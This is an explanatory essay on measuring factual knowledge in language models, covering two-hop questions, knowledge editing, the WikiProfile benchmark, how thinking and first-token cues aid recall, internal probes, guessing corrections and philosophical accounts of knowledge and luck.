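A tester who wants to know whether a model knows the facts should let it think before answering. A person asked to name the spouse of a song's performer may need to pause to think of the performer, but still knows both facts. Written thinking also makes it easier to find the cause of a wrong answer. If the model writes that Paul McCartney performed "Imagine" and then correctly names McCartney's wife, the tester can see that the mistake was about the performer, provided that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

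Tests in which the model answers without thinking first instead measure how closely the facts are connected in its weights. This matters to developers whose products answer immediately to save time or money, and to anyone who wants to edit the facts.

### When the facts are in the prompt

A model may fail to join two facts even when both are in its prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pre-trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, most of them on a trillion tokens of web text, and asked them a very simple two-hop question. The prompt stated the birth years of three people, then named three others and said whose birth year each shared. The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three. All the facts were in the prompt, so the model did not need to recall any from training. Guessing at random among the three years would score 33.3 percent.

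Almost every model scored within 5 points of guessing. The only exceptions were the 8-billion-weight Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which scored about 50 percent. By the formula for guessing, that amounts to following the link only a quarter of the time:

$$c=\frac{0.5-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx 0.25.$$

Adding 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text removed most of even this advantage. The models could read the facts but still failed to combine two of them. When Allen-Zhu left out the unrelated text and asked for a birth year that the prompt stated directly, they got at least 99.1 percent right.

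These models came straight from pre-training, without the fine-tuning that chat models receive, and had to answer without reasoning first. Companies now train their models on far more text, and much of it includes worked reasoning. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pre-training because he thinks the skill is hard to add later. So his result doesn't predict how current assistants will perform, but it does show that a model can fail a two-hop question for reasons unrelated to which facts it knows.

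Fine-tuned models can have the same trouble, at least when the prompt contains irrelevant material. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random once a prompt includes distracting premises. Balesni and colleagues got a somewhat better result with Llama 3 8B, which scored above chance without chain-of-thought reasoning when the prompt mixed the two facts it needed with the facts for ten other chains.

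If a model answers both single questions correctly but fails the two-hop question, the tester can ask the two-hop question again, either with both facts in the prompt and no thinking allowed, or without the facts and with thinking allowed.

| Facts in the prompt, no thinking | Facts not in the prompt, thinking allowed | Likely reason for the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The model has trouble joining any two facts in one step. The failure says nothing about these two. |
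| Right | Right | The model has both facts but cannot connect them in its weights without writing out the bridge. |
| Right | Wrong | One of the facts is shaky. The written steps may show which. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The question may be unclear, or the relation may be harder than it looks. The tester should try it on people. |

The tester should repeat this for several facts of the same type, since one answer in any cell could be luck.

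### Changing a fact and checking the consequences

A model may have learned a famous fact's consequences separately from the fact itself. Changing the fact avoids this problem. Knowledge editing means changing a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, usually without retraining the whole model. If someone edits a model to give Florence as the place where Anne Redpath died, no training text will contain the conclusions that follow, so the model can reach them only by using the new fact. Cohen and colleagues call the further changes that follow from an edit ripple effects.

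An edit like this calls for some questions whose answers should change and some whose answers should stay the same.

| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| In which city did Anne Redpath die? | Edinburgh | Florence |
| In which city did the painter of *The Indian Rug* die? | Edinburgh | Florence |
| In which country did Anne Redpath die? | Scotland or the United Kingdom | Italy |
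| Which river runs through the city where she died? | The Water of Leith | The Arno |
| In which town was she born? | Galashiels | Galashiels |
| In which city did the painter Samuel Peploe die? | Edinburgh | Edinburgh |

The list leaves out questions that the edit does not settle, such as whether Redpath lived in Italy. A model could reasonably answer those either way.

The question about the painting is much easier than the one about the river. Redpath painted *The Indian Rug*, so the answer is "Florence", the word that the edit trained the model to produce. The answer to the river question is a fact about Florence that the model learned long before the edit, and the model can reach it only if it treats Florence as the place where Redpath died.

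*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) measured this difference in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using MQuAKE, a collection of edits and two-hop questions by Zhong and colleagues. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact and some paraphrases of it, the models recalled the fact 97 to 100 percent of the time, and they knew 86 to 91 percent of the facts needed for the other hop. Without writing out any reasoning, they correctly answered 81 to 89 percent of the questions whose answer was the newly trained word, but 30 percent of those where the new fact supplied only the bridge, as in the river question.

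The edit accounts for only part of the low figure. Before it, the models answered 51 to 54 percent of the same chains without thinking, using their original facts. The edit lowered that by more than 20 points. After the edit, Qwen2.5 completed only 37 percent of the chains it could complete before.

An average over all the questions would hide most of this. In the standard set of 300 MQuAKE cases for Qwen2.5, the newly trained word was the answer in 241, and the overall score after fine-tuning was 71 percent. That score alone would suggest that the model had largely learned the new facts. A method called CaKE, which adds practice questions written by another language model, raised the overall score to 75 percent, but it scored 27 percent on the questions where the new fact was only the bridge, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

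In 25 to 56 percent of the errors on these questions, the model gave the new word as its answer. For example, a model taught that a woman is now a citizen of Japan would answer "Japan" when asked for her country's head of state. Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model a word to output, while getting from the country to its head of state requires the model to represent Japan in its middle layers, much as it does when it reads the word in a sentence.

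To test this, Shi took the model's internal state from reading a neutral sentence about the new entity and copied it into the edited model at the point where the question describes the bridge. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised the accuracy of the edited Qwen2.5 models from 21–28 percent to about 54 percent. Copying in the state for an unrelated entity, or for the old one, gave at most 20 percent. The models could still do the other hop, so the fault lay in how the edit had stored the new fact.

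Shi then changed the training so that a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the edited person would produce the same internal state as the new country's name. Edited facts now worked better in two-hop questions than the models' original facts, at 71 percent against 54 for Qwen2.5. The gap was also more than 10 points for the other two models. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 14 billion weights. The training also uses phrases that describe the bridge much as two-hop questions do, so some of the gain may come from practice with such phrases. Still, the paper shows that the same new fact can be easy or hard for a model to use, depending on how it was added.

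After ordinary fine-tuning, the models also gave wrong answers about facts that the edit should not have changed. Shi asked the edited models about the same relation for other subjects, using facts they had got right before the edit. Qwen2.5 now got 42 percent of them right, and Llama 3 got 26 percent. Even with Shi's own method, the figures were only 66 and 46 percent. In the Redpath example, an edited model might also say that Samuel Peploe died in Florence. A model that now gives the new answer for everyone has not learned a fact about Redpath, though it would pass a test with questions only about her.

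The edited models in these tests had to answer without thinking first. A thinking model would probably do better, since it could write "Florence" and then reason about the Arno, as Balesni and colleagues' models did with invented spouses. But it would first have to write the new city, and the old one appears in everything it read about Redpath before the edit. A developer who relies on thinking to apply an edit to related questions should therefore check the final answer and also look for "Edinburgh" in the written steps.

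## Wrong answers: is the fact missing or out of reach?

If a model wrongly answers "Glasgow" when asked where Anne Redpath died, it may lack the fact, or it may have encoded the fact but be unable to recall it. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to separate these cases. They test every fact with ordinary questions and in a setting that makes the answer as easy as possible to produce.

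### How WikiProfile works

Calderon and colleagues started from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, since companies very probably train their models on Wikipedia. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose names, dates and other items that the preceding text narrowed to one answer but that a reader could not easily guess. Gemini then wrote questions about each item and searched the web for other answers. If any question about a fact had more than one answer, the researchers dropped the whole fact. This left 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each.

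One fact Calderon and colleagues test is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. They test whether a model has encoded this fact by giving it the article's opening, stopping just before Paterson's name, and asking it to continue. Because chat models do not always continue a text as expected, they also try the same passage with a question about the bassist at the end. They test whether the model knows the fact by asking four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two give his name and ask for the band, with one formal and one conversational wording of each. The last four items are the same questions with four answer options.

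Let $g(q)$ be the share of a model's eight answers to question $q$ that are correct, leaving out any that cannot be graded. If $E_f$ is the pair of tasks with the passage and $Q_f$ is the set of four questions without it, then

$$\text{encoded}\iff\exists q\in E_f:\ g(q)>0.5,\qquad \text{known}\iff\forall q\in Q_f:\ g(q)>0.5.$$

The models do the passage tasks without thinking, and answer the four questions both with and without thinking. Calderon and colleagues use the results to sort the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentages for three of the 13 models they tested.

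| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

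Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 26 to 34 percent without thinking, or 11 to 12 percent with it. (The paper's introduction gives the range without thinking as 25 to 33 percent, but the two models' figures add up to 26 and 34.) So most of their errors were on facts they had encoded. GPT-5.2 had encoded only 92 percent of the facts, but more than 70 percent of its errors were still failures of recall.

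WikiProfile takes its facts from the first paragraphs of encyclopedia articles, and a benchmark of more obscure facts would give lower encoding figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that a few facts appear very often on the web while most hardly appear at all, and that each model memorises the facts above some frequency and misses those below it. If so, the share of a benchmark's facts that a model has encoded depends mainly on how rare those facts are.

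In the Gemma 3 family, the larger model was better at recalling the facts it had encoded. The model with 27 billion weights directly recalled 47 percent of them, compared with 6 percent for the smallest model, which has 1 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall. Between the two models, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. But a model can fail to recall only what it has encoded, and the larger model had encoded over five times as many facts, probably including harder ones.

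### Which encoded facts are hard to recall

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. The gap in recall is about four times as wide as the gap in encoding, and they take this as evidence that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to reach.

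The comparison changes if we count failures. Gemini failed to encode rare facts 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5 percent versus 0.5), but failed to recall them only 2.4 times as often (36.7 percent versus 15.4). Rarity does affect storage, but recall matters more for reducing this model's wrong answers because recall failures account for far more of them.

Direction also matters. GPT-5 correctly answered both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 percent. It answered all four for about 65 percent, so it failed in both directions on only

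$$17.1+26.0-35.4\approx 8$$

percent of them. For more than three quarters of the encoded facts that GPT-5 counted as not recalling, it could produce the fact in one direction. Someone who needed to know who played bass in Love and Money might get the right answer from it, even though its profile for that fact was the same as if it had failed every question.

When the models could choose from four options, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a model might pick the right band by recalling who formed each of the four bands, as Lin and colleagues' models seemed to do with invented celebrities. The multiple-choice result is good evidence that the models have encoded these facts, but does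 not show whether they have encoded them in both directions.

None of the 104 comparisons between formal and conversational wordings showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. But these comparisons used total scores, which can hide changes in individual answers, as they did in Faghih and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

A model might complete the passage about Love and Money by guessing instead of remembering. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that are hard to guess and by not letting the models reason before answering. The smallest Gemma 3 had encoded only 14 percent of the facts, which suggests that the passages didn't give the answers away, since it would have scored higher if they had. But a small model is also worse at guessing. A large one might use what it has learned about Glasgow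 musicians of the 1980s to name a plausible bassist, even if its training data didn't include who joined this band.

We can work out how much guessing would matter. If GPT-5 guessed correctly for a share $g$ of the facts that it had not stored, its true encoding rate would be

$$\frac{0.953-g}{1-g}.$$

This is 94 percent if $g$ is 0.2 and 91 percent if $g$ is 0.5. GPT-5 would have to guess most of the answers to overturn the conclusion, which is hard to believe for names like Bobby Paterson. Guessing matters more for weaker models. Setting $g=0.5$ lowers the encoding rate of the largest Gemma 3 from 76 to 53 percent. A tester could measure $g$ by giving a model similar passages about people and events from after its training and counting how often it fills the gap correctly.

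The scoring rules are a bigger concern. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. Suppose a model had a 0.9 chance of passing any task or question, with or without the passage, and the results were independent. It would encode $1-0.1^2=99$ percent of the facts and know $0.9^4\approx66$ percent, a gap of 33 points, even though the passage made no difference. Real results are not independent, and the popularity figures show that some encoded facts are much harder to recall than others. Still, some of the gap comes from requiring one success for encoding and four for knowledge. Calderon and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that one reproduction is enough to show storage, while knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. That justifies both definitions, but to measure how much the passage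 helps, a tester should compare one task that includes it with one question that does not.

The passage tasks can also miss learned facts. A model may have learned about Paterson from an interview but still fail to complete the Wikipedia sentence, so an encoding failure on WikiProfile does not prove that the weights contain nothing about him.

### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not directly recall, and fewer than 20 percent of the facts that they had not encoded. That is the pattern to expect if thinking helps a model reach what it has stored. Working an answer out from other facts would produce some of the same pattern, because a model that has not stored the target fact may lack related ones too.

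Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps with questions that need only one fact. They asked three models 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 simpler questions about subjects such as people and companies. They took up to 100 answers to each question with thinking on and off. For every model and both sets of questions, thinking increased the share of questions that received at least one right answer. On SimpleQA, it nearly doubled that share for Qwen3 32B. The few questions that required several steps did not benefit more than the rest, so joining facts was not the main reason thinking helped.

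The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the simpler questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for computation whatever they contain. On SimpleQA, the benefit increased with length up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real thinking.

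The content of the thinking accounts for much of the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts Gemini had written while thinking, removed any that tied the answer to the question, and gave the remaining list to the model with thinking off. It did much better than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, Gemini wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately. Given the facts from its own thinking, which covered the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra.

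That example also shows how hard it can be to separate recall from inference. A model that lists the first nine kings in order and then names Birendra may have stored the order of the kings but not the fact that Birendra was the tenth. A person who counted the kings on their fingers would have worked out the answer, but few people would object to saying that they knew it.

Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When every fact in Gemini's thinking was true, its final answer on SimpleQA was right 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions probably cause errors in both the thinking and the final answer, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question and found a smaller gap.

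Some of the gain from thinking could come from more varied guessing, since one right answer in 100 was enough. WikiProfile avoids this problem by requiring a majority of answers to be right. Using that rule, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made the models trained to think more consistently right, which more varied guessing could not do. The Gemma 3 models, which think only when prompted to, mostly did not become more consistent. Thinking made them more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time.

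Even a model trained to think before answering may not think in the way that best helps it recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, although they need no such instruction for mathematics or programming. Training that rewarded correct answers to trivia questions also improved recall. So even when a model thinks before answering, a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the fact is missing.

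### The first token of the answer

People sometimes can't produce a word they are sure they know. Psychologists call this the tip-of-the-tongue state and have studied it experimentally since Brown and McNeill's work in 1966. People in this state can often give the word's meaning or first letter, and hearing its first sound often brings the word back.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open models. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. They excluded one-token answers, which the cue would give away entirely. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions, while a random first token made every model worse. The correct cue worked best when the model had already ranked that token high, fixing about two thirds of errors where it ranked second to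 fifth and less than a third where it ranked below 1,000th.

A first token also provides information. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues controlled for this by pairing questions with the same type of answer, such as two about cities. For each question, they gave the model the first token of the correct answer and, separately, the first token of the partner question's answer. They chose pairs for which the model had given both tokens about the same probability beforehand, and used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's own likely choices.

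All four models tested abandoned their original answers about equally often whether the cue was the start of the right answer or of a wrong one. But in 60 to 67 percent of cases they continued the right start with more confidence than the wrong one, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Assuming that a model either recognised the right start or had an even chance of preferring it, the models recognised it in 20 to 34 percent of these cases. So some of the corrected errors are failures of recall, and some are probably good guesses from a strong hint.

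The models could rarely find the right start without help. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the one it continued most confidently, but this helped little because the model was usually more confident about its own wrong start. A person with a word on the tip of their tongue knows they haven't found it, but a model that confidently answers "Glasgow" gives its user no sign that it might be able to produce "Edinburgh". Sok and colleagues accordingly offer the comparison as an analogy and do not claim that people and models share a mechanism.

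### Information that only a probe can read

All of these tests look for a setting in which the model produces the fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model's internal states contain facts that its outputs do not reveal. They define knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to a question $q$, $W$ a set of plausible wrong ones, and $S$ any method of scoring an answer using the model. Then

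$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big],$$

which is the share of right-wrong pairs that the score puts in the right order. Their example is a question about which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and this misled Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Right? | Probability that the model generates it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
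| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model is more likely to generate "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" is no more likely than any of them, so $K_q$ is 3/8. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the model whether each answer was correct and scored the answer by the probability that the model would say yes. This gave 5/8, because "Volvo Buses" tied with "BMW Group". The probe, which read the model's internal state, ordered all eight pairs correctly.

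For three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, then scored each question in this way. On average, $K$ was 40 percent higher with the probe's scores than with the best output-based scores. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama 3. They call this gap hidden knowledge.

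For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list by hand. For 9 percent of all the questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. This share fell to 7.2 percent when they counted only questions for which the model had sampled no correct answer in any form and gave the right one a probability below 1 percent.

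A fact's $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over all wordings of the question, but the study used only one wording of each question because of the cost. The models also answered without thinking. An answer that never came up in 1,000 tries at one wording might come up quickly in another, or after the model had written down related facts. The study therefore shows that repeated sampling from a single prompt can miss a fact, but not that the fact is out of reach of every prompt.

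The probe may also have an unfair advantage, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions about the same four relations but did no training for the output scores. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the model's output probabilities. In its main test, a probe barely improved on the model's own preference between "yes" and "no" once the model had 8 billion weights. Models gave wrong yes-or-no answers mainly because their cutoff between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

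A misplaced cutoff cannot explain the gap in $K$, because moving a cutoff does not change the order of the answers. A more damaging result in the same paper is that ten features of an answer's surface form were enough to match or beat probes when both were transferred to new data. In the 9 percent of cases, the researchers had added the right answer in the form a database gives it, while the model had generated the wrong ones, so the probe might have ranked the added answer first partly because of how it looked. A tester could check this by adding the right answer to a different question, such as the name of another real company, and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

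### Whether unreachable information is knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues compare their result with linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it. A woman who can't recall Tereshkova's name but recognises it still counts as knowing who the first woman in space was. By the same reasoning, a model that ranks Volvo Buses above every wrong answer has information that a model ranking the companies at random lacks, and it seems wrong to call both ignorant.

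The opposing argument is that we attribute knowledge in order to predict behaviour. If no wording, hint or amount of thinking ever leads the model to the answer, saying that it knows the fact doesn't help predict anything a user will see. Recognising Tereshkova's name is behaviour, so the woman who recognises it is not a close parallel to a model whose answer only a probe can find. A closer parallel would be a case in which she neither recalled nor recognised the name but a trained program could decode it from a scan of her brain, and few people would say that she knew the fact then.

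This suggests that when a model can't answer unaided, a tester should check whether it can pick out the answer, judge it correct or reach it by thinking. If it can, it makes sense to say that it knows the fact and has trouble recalling it. If only a probe can read the answer, it is safer to say that the model contains information, at least until someone shows that this information meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) illustrates why the standard matters. Its probes found the right option more often than the models chose it, but a second set of probes could usually predict the model's choice from the same internal states, often with over 90 percent accuracy. So the states contained information about the right option, but that information did not always determine the model's answer.

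The distinction matters less for some purposes. Someone who wants to be sure that a model cannot reveal private information should worry about anything its weights contain, because a later prompt or fine-tuning might bring it out.

### What it takes to show that a model does not know

To show that a model has encoded a fact, a tester needs one setting in which it reliably produces an answer it could not have guessed. To show that it has not, the tester would have to rule out every setting. Repeating the same question helps only a little. If a model gives no right answer in eight tries, it could still have a 31 percent chance of success on each try, since

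$$(1-0.31)^8\approx 0.05.$$

A thousand failures bring that limit down to 0.3 percent, but only for the wording that the tester used.

"The model does not know this fact" can also mean that the model does not meet WikiProfile's standard, which requires success on all four questions. Reliably failing one sound question is enough to fall short of it. Writers should specify which meaning they intend, because it is easy to show that a model cannot answer a reverse question and then write as if the fact were missing from its weights.

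A wrong answer can also come from an ambiguous question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of a painting called "Madonna and Child", a title that many works share. The paper also flags any question about a scientist if another scientist with the same name had at least 100 citations. Such checks are especially important for obscure subjects, where testers are looking for gaps in a model's knowledge. Having another model write the questions does not help much. When GPT-5 was asked for questions at several levels of rarity, about 82 percent of its suggestions fell in the lowest two levels, whichever level was requested.

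Suppose a model can't name the bassist who helped form the band Love and Money. The tester can try increasingly strong help and compare each result with a baseline that shows how well the same help works when a model doesn't know the fact.

| What the tester tries | What success suggests | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Other wordings, and the reverse question | The model can recall the fact only from some questions | How often it gives Paterson's name for other Scottish bands |
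| Thinking, with an instruction to recall related facts | The model has trouble reaching the fact directly | Thinking about a band that formed after its training |
| Four bassists to choose from | The model can recognise the name | The 25 percent expected from guessing |
| The start of the article, up to the name | The model has encoded the sentence | Similar passages about bands that formed after its training |
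| The first token of the name | The model can complete the name once started | The first token of another bassist's name |

If every attempt to draw out the fact fails, the tester has good evidence, though not proof, that it is missing. The tester can get more direct evidence only if the event happened after the model's training, or if the training text is public and can be searched for Paterson's name alongside the band's.

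A developer who claims to have removed a fact from a model has neither kind of evidence, because the fact was in the training text. A fair test would compare the edited model with a similar model trained without that fact. The edited model should do no better on any row of the table.

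## Right answers: recall, guess or shortcut?

Someone who has never heard of the actor Jean Marais can still guess his native language, because Jean is a typical French name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) imagine a quiz contestant who gets this question right. The quizmaster then asks about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and the contestant says "Italian". The contestant scores 50 percent, but we would doubt that they knew even the first answer.

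BERT behaved much like this contestant. The smaller version, BERT-base, gave French as Marais's native language and Italian as Ceccaldi's. For three other French-speaking actors, Sylvia Lopez, Annick Alane and Orane Demazis, it gave Spanish, English and Albanian.

### Clues in the name and the template

To find out how much such clues had raised BERT's scores, Poerner and colleagues deleted every LAMA question whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. These made up 12 percent of all the questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. They also asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name was common in, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2 percent.

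Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received, in place of each name, a list of numbers summarising how Wikipedia uses it. Deleting the questions hardly changed that version's score, from 29.1 to 28.2 percent, so the remaining questions were not much harder for a model that could not see the names. This makes it less likely that the deleted questions were simply about better-known subjects. Still, BERT may have known some of the deleted facts, because the filter removes the question about Marais whether or not BERT knew the answer.

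The wording of a question can also suggest an answer, whoever the question is about. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid the subject as well as the object, so that BERT-large was given only "was born in" between two gaps. For more than half of the relations, the answers it favoured correlated above 0.6 with those it gave when the subjects were included. They also built a new set of facts for LAMA's relations, in which every possible answer was right equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on the new set. Its five most frequent answers for each relation made up 52 percent of its predictions, though the five most common right answers covered only 8 percent of the facts.

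Some of that drop probably reflects rarer answers, which BERT was less likely to have learned. That explanation works less well for the results of individual templates. For questions about where someone worked, "used to work in" gave 11 percent accuracy and "was born in" gave 40 percent. The second template describes a birthplace instead of a workplace, but it elicits places that fit the answer key better.

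Later studies looked for the source of these guesses. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) found that properties of the training data causally affect models' predictions. Current tests also have shortcuts, including tests that aren't two-hop. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) treats it as a warning sign if a model beats chance when shown only the answer options.

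### Correcting a score for guessing

The correction for guessing on two-hop questions works for any test. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, and guesses correctly at a rate $g$ when it doesn't know, the share $k$ of the facts that it knows is

$$k=\frac{p-g}{1-g}.$$

If a model gets 70 percent of four-option questions right and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows about $(0.70-0.25)/0.75=60\%$ of the facts. *MuseBench* (2026) corrects its scores this way. *STEER-ME* (2025) deducts $1/(n-1)$ points for each wrong answer to a question with $n$ options, which gives the same result, $0.70-0.30/3=0.60$.

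The formula also gives the share of right answers that come from knowledge, $k/p$. Here that is about 86 percent, so about one right answer in seven is a lucky guess, though the formula can't be used to tell which ones.

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks blindly among all the options. A model that could rule out two of the four options, and knew nothing else, would score 50 percent, and by the formula it would know a third of the facts. A model that tended to choose popular misconceptions could score below 25 percent, which would give a negative result. If $g$ is 0.44, the rate that Ye and colleagues measured for the largest OLMo 2, a score of 70 percent means that the model knows only 46 percent of the facts and that a third of its right answers are lucky guesses.

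A tester should therefore measure the guessing rate instead of assuming it. The tester can also change the task so that partial knowledge shows up separately. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing in which the model lists every option it classifies as wrong. It earns a share of the point for each wrong option it eliminates, but nothing if it eliminates the right answer.

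### Controls for a single answer

The correction applies to a whole test. To check one right answer, such as "French" for Jean Marais, a tester needs to know what the model would output from the clues alone.

| Control | What to ask | What counts against recall |
|---|---|---|
| Invented subject | The native language of an invented actor called Jean, with an instruction to guess if unsure | The model says French about as often as it does for Marais |
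| Swapped subject | The native language of Daniel Ceccaldi and others whose names mislead | The model gives the language that the name suggests |
| Clue removed | The native language of an unnamed actor | The model still says French |
| Repeated samples | The original question several times, in several wordings | The answers vary |

A failed swap is only indirect evidence, because a model may know about Marais but not about Ceccaldi. The evidence becomes persuasive if the model answers according to the name in most of a dozen such cases.

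Testing a model on invented subjects can make it look more careful than it is. *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (Jacomy and Borra, 2024) reports that when ChatGPT was asked for the birth date of Zuhaitz Herry, an invented name, it sometimes replied that it could find no information. But when asked about Jon Micah Sumrall, a real singer of modest fame, it gave a different date almost every time. A model may decline to guess about an unfamiliar name and still guess freely about a real person it knows little about. The table therefore includes an instruction to guess, and the tester should also ask about obscure real people.

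In their main experiment, Jacomy and Borra tried to detect lucky answers by checking whether a model gave the same answer when the request was reworded. They asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 wordings and settings that kept randomness as low as possible. GPT-4 was right 54.4 percent of the time overall, but 90.8 percent of the time for people whose date was the same across all 32 wordings. Consistency was much less useful for judging a weaker model, Falcon-7B, which gave the same date every time for about 20 people and was right about one of them.

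Repeating a question can reveal a lucky answer if the tester also measures how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. It can't reveal a guess that the model gives every time, such as the most common object, which the ParaRel baseline always gave.

How hard the answer is to guess matters more. Suppose that a model knows half of the facts of a certain kind. If it guesses the rest correctly at a rate $g$, the share of its right answers that are knowledge is

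$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,g}.$$

Suppose a model recalls half the answers and guesses the rest, with probability $g$ of guessing right. For birthdays, $g$ is about 1/365 even if the model knows the year, so 99.7 percent of its right answers come from recall. If a name alone gives the right native language 60 percent of the time, only 62.5 percent of right answers come from recall. Asking when Marais was born is therefore a better test of recall than asking for Marais's native language.

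### Being right by luck

Philosophers call this problem epistemic luck. Many had long thought that knowledge was justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that such a belief can be true by accident. Jacomy and Borra repeat an example in which thirsty travellers see what looks like water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. Their belief was justified and true, yet few people would say they knew there was water there.

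Jacomy and Borra argue that perfect agreement across wordings is enough to rule out luck of this kind. GPT-4 gave 24 February 1955 as Steve Jobs's birth date all 32 times, so on their view it knows when he was born. Their test resembles what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false. But a model that always infers the answer from the name could also say "French" for Marais in every wording.

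Nozick's sensitivity condition is better at excluding such answers. It requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. If Marais had grown up speaking Italian, a model that relies on the name would still have said French. A tester can't change the facts about Marais, but can ask about people with French names who grew up speaking another language. The swapped subjects serve this purpose. Neither condition depends on how confident the believer is.

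### Whether knowing requires confidence

In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford described a man who says he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, he gives several correct dates, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I, but believes he is guessing. He had once learned these dates and forgotten doing so. Radford thought the man knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 even though he did not believe it.

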